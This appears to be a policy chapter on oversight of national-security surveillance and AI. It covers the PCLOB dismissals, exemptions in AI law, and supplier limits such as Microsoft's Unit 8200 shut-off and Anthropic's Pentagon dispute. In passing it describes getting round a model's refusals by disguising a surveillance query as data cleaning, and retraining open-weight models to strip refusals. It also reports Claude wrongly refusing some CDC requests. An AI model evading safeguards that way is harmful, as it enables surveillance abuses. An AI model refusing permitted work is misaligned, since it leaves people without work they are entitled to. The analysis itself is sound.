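On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed the board's Democratic members and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was about to leave anyway. Trump dismissed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, both of whom he had nominated in his first term, after they refused to resign. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, so the board had no quorum.

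LeBlanc and Felten sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, they alleged that the dismissals were meant only to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated civil liberties. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour.

The 2004 law said that members served at the president's pleasure. The 2007 law dropped the phrase without replacing it. Walton inferred from the board's structure and purpose that Congress had meant to protect its members from dismissal without good cause. The Justice Department replied on appeal that Congress would hardly have created such a protection without saying so, an argument that MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) summarises. Both readings are reasonable,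 and Congress could have avoided the dispute by stating in the 2007 law whether members could be dismissed without good cause.

In July 2025 the appeals court let the dismissals stand while it considered the case (D.C. Circuit, 2025). It thought the government was likely to win, because the president can generally dismiss senior officials unless a statute clearly says otherwise. It also followed the Supreme Court's reasoning in another case that the government is harmed more when a dismissed official keeps exercising executive power than an official is harmed by being wrongly kept out of office. That comparison leaves out any harm to the travellers and phone users whose treatment the board would have reviewed.

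The appeal then waited for a decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates business. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing FTC commissioners without cause, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed such limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision directly covers only the FTC, but that similar protections at dozens of agencies now look insecure.

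The oversight board has a better claim than most agencies to survive the ruling. The Supreme Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, and pointed to the FTC's power to make regulations, decide cases and sue, none of which the board can do. But LeBlanc and Felten would still have to persuade the judges that the statute protects them. The case was undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the two men.

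Winning the case would now achieve little. Felten's term ended in January 2025, and Walton's order would have let him stay for a year at most. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if he rejoined Williams, the board would have two members, one short of a quorum, unless the Senate confirmed somebody else. A president who dismisses a watchdog illegally can therefore get much of what he wants by making the case last long enough.

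The dismissals also mattered in Europe, because the EU's 2023 decision letting companies send personal data to the United States relied partly on the board's role in checking American safeguards. In principle, that reliance gives the US government a commercial reason to keep the board independent. The reason has been weak so far, since the EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, when the board had a single member. Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*, an interview with LeBlanc, covers data transfers among other subjects.

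### A report under one member

The board's staff kept working. PCLOB called the 2025 fiscal year the most productive in its history, although that year began almost four months before the dismissals. Its reports that year covered the watchlist, facial recognition at airports and other subjects. The board ended the year with fewer than 30 full-time employees. Staff were still examining the government's efforts against domestic terrorism, and that project might extend to the memorandum NSPM-7. The board could not open a separate project on the memorandum because it had no quorum when Trump signed it.

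In April 2026 the staff published a report on Section 702, while Congress was deciding whether to renew it. The report concluded that the programme had significant intelligence value and that recent reforms had improved compliance. It also repeated the FBI officials' worry that hesitant agents could miss threats.

Critics attacked the report's origin more than its evidence. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a BethCLOB report", after Beth Williams, and a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union said nobody should take it seriously. According to Nextgov, the board replied that staff had followed rules its members adopted in October 2024, when they still had a quorum.

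The reply is fair but incomplete. The findings on compliance also broadly agree with those of the Justice Department's Inspector General, so dismissing them because of who approved them would be a mistake. The worry about missed threats is less well supported.

The 2026 report contained no dissenting opinion. In 2023, a majority of the board had recommended that the surveillance court approve searches for Americans' messages, and Williams had dissented, so readers could compare the two arguments. In 2026, Williams was the only member left, and a legislator reading the report could not tell which of its conclusions LeBlanc or Felten would have challenged after seeing the same classified files.

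### The case for and against presidential control

One argument for letting presidents remove members of an oversight board is that presidents answer to voters for terrorist attacks and the members do not. The majority in *Slaughter* held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. A member whom nobody could dismiss might also spend six years pursuing a private cause, and agencies might speak more openly to a reviewer the president trusts.

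The three dissenting justices answered that the Constitution has no specific provision on removal and that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887. There is a simpler answer for a watchdog like the oversight board, because the president can reject its recommendations, whereas an FTC order that he opposes damages his policy. He loses only the ability to reject the board's recommendations without the public hearing the other side, and Congress created the board partly so that the public would hear it.

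A reviewer who can lose her job over a finding has a reason to soften it. Such softening is hard to prove, because a sentence she decides not to write leaves no trace. Outsiders rarely learn of the pressure, and they learned of the White House's edits to the first board's report only because Davis resigned.

Protection from dismissal would not be enough, though, since a president can decline to nominate anyone. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by requiring agencies to have a quorum, or a supermajority, before they act. This would restrain a president who wanted to use a regulator aggressively, but it would help one who wanted to avoid scrutiny, because vacancies could stop a watchdog from acting.

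Congress could instead let any remaining member open an investigation and demand documents, but require a quorum before anyone publishes conclusions in the board's name. A lone member could publish under her own name. Congress could also move the work to its own audit office, GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. GAO has already produced the most detailed public account of the watchlist, but intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests, so Congress would also need to strengthen GAO's access.

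### The exemptions for national security

A protected reviewer still needs rules to apply, and the two main international laws on AI leave much of this field out.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. The Act generally does cover police work, even when it concerns terrorism. A police force that uses a face-recognition program to find a bomber therefore has to comply with the Act, while a security service that uses the same program to track the bomber's friends does not. If the service then lends the program to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use.

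The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence. It also allows a state not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights, and respect democratic institutions. This wording is better than the EU's because it states a condition, but a state that uses the exemption does not have to show anyone that it has met the condition.

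The case for exemptions is serious. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments would probably have blocked an AI Act that ignored this. Public documentation could reveal to terrorists or hostile states what an intelligence service can detect. A regulator that mainly oversees civilian AI, such as recruitment software, may have no staff with security clearance. Exempt systems are also still subject to other laws, including the European Convention on Human Rights and each country's rules for its intelligence services.

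These arguments make a better case for special inspectors and secret files than for having no AI rules. The AI Act requires police and border authorities to register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Intelligence services could do the same, with a body like the CTIVD reading the entries.

If border police ran Beacon, the Act's rules for high-risk systems would require risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. Because of the exemption, EU law on AI would require none of these from a security service, and any safeguards would depend on the country. Dutch inspectors could ask to see the model, but in a country without such inspectors, the meal effect might go unnoticed for years.

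Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur, told Baroni that the AI Act is "otherwise quite good", but that its exemptions remove some of the most dangerous uses from effective regulation.

### American rules on AI for national security

The United States has no general AI statute and therefore no exemptions from one. The Biden administration wrote the first government-wide rules for AI in national-security systems in October 2024, as a presidential memorandum with a detailed framework. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone.

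It treated some other uses as high-impact, such as classifying a person as a known or suspected terrorist where this could affect their liberty or immigration status. An AI tool that picked names for the FBI's watchlist would very likely qualify. Agencies had to assess the risks of high-impact uses, test the systems in realistic conditions, look for unlawful discrimination, train users and keep a yearly inventory.

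The word "solely" leaves the same gap here as in the FBI's own rules. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the requirements for a high-impact system. Most of the people who checked compliance worked for the agencies they were checking.

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's general executive order on AI but not the national-security memorandum. His administration's April 2025 rules for federal AI, which define the "high-impact" label in the public inventories, exclude national-security systems. Because the 2024 framework is presidential policy, a president can rewrite it without Congress, and a person whom an agency has wrongly classified cannot sue to enforce it. Statutes such as Section 702 are harder to change, but they mainly govern what agencies collect and search, not how well a model must work.

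### What the proposals would change

Saul published a position paper on AI and counter-terrorism in October 2025. GCHQ's director of legal affairs was on the panel that discussed it at a UN Human Rights Council side event in March 2026, so the intelligence agencies have at least engaged with the argument. The event's concept note called on states to reject the exemptions for national security and border control.

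Saul's most important recommendation here is for an AI regulator, a human-rights body or an ombudsperson with the power, resources and expertise to monitor secret uses of AI. In countries that now rely on the services' own lawyers, this would give an outsider access for the first time. It would do less in a country where the government picks a loyal official to run the new body. A well-funded regulator with a compliant head could even be worse than none, since the government could cite its approval.

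Eleven civil-liberties groups sent Saul detailed suggestions on facial recognition while he was preparing the paper. Their submission, INCLO's *Toxic Surveillance* (2025), generally opposes police use of the technology, but lists minimum safeguards for countries that allow it:

- a specific law that sets out when the police may use it
- an assessment of its effect on rights before each new kind of use
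- a ban on searching live or recorded video
- no questioning or arrest based on a match alone
- oversight bodies with the power to audit the system

The rule about matches has the best evidence behind it. INCLO cites the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his wife and children on suspicion of stealing a watch. An analyst had chosen his photograph although it was only the ninth most likely match. A second algorithm returned 243 candidates, none of them Williams, and a search of an FBI database found nobody. Any independent check, such as asking where he had been on the day of the theft, might have prevented the arrest.

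That rule would not have helped Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow protester, because the police had identified the right man. The ban on video searches could have, since it would deny the police the tool altogether. But it would also stop them from searching station cameras for a bomber still at large, which is the objection most governments would raise first. An exception for an imminent threat to life, with a judge's approval, would meet much of that objection. In Russia, the authorities would probably have applied the exception so broadly that the ban had little effect.

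Privacy International and Statewatch staff, writing in Just Security before negotiations on the 2026 review of the UN's global counter-terrorism strategy, also wanted the review to call on states to refrain from using AI that cannot comply with human-rights law, and to assess systems before and during use. Asked which of his 17 recommendations he would keep if he could keep only one, Saul chose human-rights due diligence by states, regional organisations and the UN itself. But the American draft that circulated in June 2026 made cuts to the references to privacy and surveillance.

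The strategy is a General Assembly resolution, so even the campaigners' preferred text would not have bound any state. A government that wants to track down dissidents can also do its own due diligence and find nothing wrong. The part addressed to the UN is more promising, because the UN controls its own assistance. It already has a due diligence policy for support to national security forces, and Ní Aoláin found in 2023 that the travel programme behind goTravel had gone ahead without due regard to it. Just Security recommends giving UN human-rights officials a role in such projects and agreeing in advance when to suspend them. Under such rules, Azerbaijan's government might have had to release journalists before it received help with its passenger data law.

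## Limits set by suppliers and export controls

Companies can attach conditions to their help too, and governments buy much of their technology from them. Suppose the border agency behind Beacon, the invented system that scores airline passengers, gets its AI model from a private company. The company has four ways to limit what the agency does with it:

- **Contract terms** forbid certain uses, such as scoring people on religion.
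- **Built-in refusals** come from training the model to turn down certain requests.
- **Monitoring** means looking for forbidden uses while the agency works.
- **Withdrawal** means ending the service.

### What still works on a classified network

These limits are much weaker if the agency runs its own copy of the model on a network that the company cannot reach.

| Limit | On the company's servers | On the agency's classified network |
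|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company can partly check whether the agency obeys | The terms still bind the agency, but the company has to take its word |
| Built-in refusals | They work, and the company can change them | They work unless the agency can retrain the model |
| Monitoring | It works, within the company's privacy promises | The company sees only what the agency chooses to share |
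| Withdrawal | The company can close the account | The company can stop updates and support, but the copy keeps running |

Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude for American national-security agencies, is close to the right-hand column. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a monitoring tool assigns risk scores to users' requests, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the defence department used the model.

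Refusals built into a model are the most durable limit, but the purpose of a request is often unclear from the request itself. A model might refuse to list everyone who attended the anti-war protests that Dana Ruiz organised in Denver, but an analyst could instead ask it to match a column of phone locations with a column of home addresses, which looks like routine data cleaning. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

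### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that the unit reportedly began doing this in 2022 because it lacked the capacity to store a whole population's calls itself. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Sources in the unit said it had used the recordings to plan airstrikes and justify arrests.

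Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but the company had not found the breach. After a first review, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had no evidence of the Israeli defence ministry breaking its terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, but that does not explain the failure here, because the recordings were on Microsoft's servers. The review probably missed the breach partly because Microsoft does not open customers' files in such investigations. Some employees may also have kept quiet. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an article from a business and human rights institute, attributes the review's result partly to the silence of those who knew most.

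A law firm then did a second review using Microsoft's financial records, emails and other internal documents, without opening the ministry's files. The firm found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, and on 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, company president Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

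The Israeli military did not defend the programme on the record at the time. The security case for it is clear, since Israeli intelligence had failed to foresee the Hamas attack that killed about 1,200 people in October 2023. But that case supports listening to suspects more strongly than it supports recording everybody.

Unnamed military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had backed up its data and that the shut-off had not damaged the military's capabilities. They had reason to play down any loss, but other reports suggest the unit was prepared. According to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. CBS News reported that, according to intelligence sources, the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud service instead.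 Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about this. Microsoft's decision therefore probably interrupted the surveillance without ending it.

Microsoft's later reforms may matter more. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises better checks before Microsoft signs national-security contracts, and describes a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. A company has more leverage before a contract starts than after the customer has made backups. Employees' reports could also reveal misuse that Microsoft would otherwise not see because of its privacy promises.

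### Anthropic and the US defence department

Anthropic and the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed about what a contract should allow. The company's policy for the department permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

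Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, set out its case in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do so for a whole population. An agency could legally learn which protests a person attended, who went with them and which clinic they visited afterwards. Amodei argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

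The department argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the department could carry out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), officials also doubted whether the software would keep working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

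A commander has good reason to want to know in advance that a tool will work. This is a better argument against built-in refusals than against the surveillance clause, because the clause could not make Claude Gov refuse anything.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. He threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The department then excluded the company under two different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about the result:

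- On 27 August the federal court in California set aside the designation under one law. It found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government, and that the company had no back door into systems already in use.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) treats the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as a risk the law covers. The majority held that the company's good intentions made no difference.

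Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the 2018 law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore appears to remain in force in December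 2026. The California ruling may not be final either, since Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

It is less clear what other laboratories accepted. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, and he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. The department and OpenAI announced a deal around the time of Trump's order. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) notes that even OpenAI later called the deal confusing. OpenAI said that its agreement allowed all lawful purposes but also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. Without the full contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the department accepted from OpenAI something close to the limit it had rejected from Anthropic, or whether OpenAI's limit added little to existing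 law.

An "any lawful use" clause gives no protection against repression that the law permits. If Congress made it a terrorist offence to organise a strike, using AI to find strike organisers would become lawful. Anthropic's terms would still have barred searching the whole population for organisers. But they did not prevent an agency from using Claude to investigate one named organiser, and their ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans.

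### Whether a company should limit an elected government

Many people who dislike mass surveillance may still be uneasy about letting a company decide whether to allow it. Voters cannot remove a company's head as they can a president. Executives also usually lack the classified evidence, and they must please customers, employees and investors. If only two or three companies make the best models, their preferences could restrict a government almost as much as a law would.

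The main reply is that a company does not govern by declining to sell. Smith wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides what to offer. Amodei agreed that the department could choose its contractors, and offered to help it move to another supplier. In March 2026 a judge wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. If a company refuses, a government can still build the tool, buy it elsewhere or ask the legislature for new powers.

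This reply is convincing when the company states its limits before the sale. It is weaker when a company cuts off an agency that already depends on its servers, a step that Berger thinks requires extreme caution. It would fail if a company secretly changed a model that an agency was using. A company could meet much of the objection by publishing its terms and giving notice, although notice also gives an abusive customer time to move its files.

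The appeal to democracy also works best when elected legislators have made the choice. Amodei points out that government purchases of personal data have drawn opposition from both parties in Congress. A statute that banned or expressly allowed AI analysis of those data would be a better answer than a contract negotiated between officials and a company. The appeal has little force where the government has never won a free election.

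A government that one company turns away can often find another that has no objection, because each company is free to choose whether to sell. IHRB contrasts Microsoft and Anthropic with Palantir, an American data-analysis company that is proud of its ties with the Israeli military.

### Export controls

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical help abroad. By refusing licences, a government can stop every company in the country from making a sale, including those willing to make it.

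EU Regulation 2021/821 controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It lists some surveillance products, such as equipment for intercepting mobile phones, that need a licence to leave the EU. It also requires a licence for unlisted surveillance products if the national authority tells the exporter that the buyer may intend them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns this from its own checks must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

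This second rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance. Ordinary cloud storage would probably fall outside it, even if an intelligence service used it to store intercepted calls. Enforcement can also be slow. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware company FinFisher with supplying Turkey without a licence, years after the alleged sale.

The United States can put a foreign organisation on its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before sending it American technology. In October 2019 it listed police bodies in Xinjiang and eight Chinese companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. By then the authorities in Xinjiang had spent more than two years using the region's policing platform to send people to camps.

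There is little sign that the listings reduced surveillance in Xinjiang. Hikvision's annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 89 billion in 2023. It might have grown faster without the listing, and restrictions on advanced chips may have slowed some products. But China has a large surveillance industry with domestic suppliers and loyal police customers, so it could replace many American parts. Export controls are more likely to work against a smaller country that cannot make its own equipment, provided the other producing countries also refuse to sell to it.

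Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, make both export controls and company terms harder to enforce. A state can run such a model offline and retrain it to remove its refusals. The licence may forbid surveillance, but the developer cannot enforce it by closing an account. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning a group of ChatGPT users who were working on a tool for monitoring social media, supposedly to send reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The tool appeared to run on Meta's open-weight model Llama.

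### The four questions applied to suppliers

| Question | Microsoft's withdrawal | Anthropic's contract terms | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the act leave a record the user cannot avoid? | Partly: Microsoft had billing and storage records, but did not read the files | No record that Anthropic can see | Of the sale, if the exporter applies for a licence, but not of later use |
| Does someone outside the user's command see it? | Yes, but Microsoft looked closely only after journalists reported it | No | The exporter's government sees the application |
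| Can that person stop or reverse it? | Microsoft could end the service, but not delete copies elsewhere | Anthropic could refuse a new contract, but not switch off a copy in use | The government can block a sale, but seldom recall what has arrived |
| Does it still work when the government itself wants the abuse? | Only until the government finds another supplier | Only until then, and the government may punish the company | Sometimes, if the buyer has no other source |

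Microsoft and Anthropic differ on the fourth question. Microsoft is an American company, so it could risk displeasing Israel. Anthropic refused its own government, which could cancel Anthropic's contracts and also exclude it from other companies' defence contracts. A foreign supplier is therefore harder to intimidate, but a security agency has more reason to avoid depending on one. Berger expects that agencies may stop relying on private companies if shut-offs become common. MI5 already builds its own speech-recognition models for technical reasons, and an agency that builds its own surveillance models has no supplier that can refuse it.
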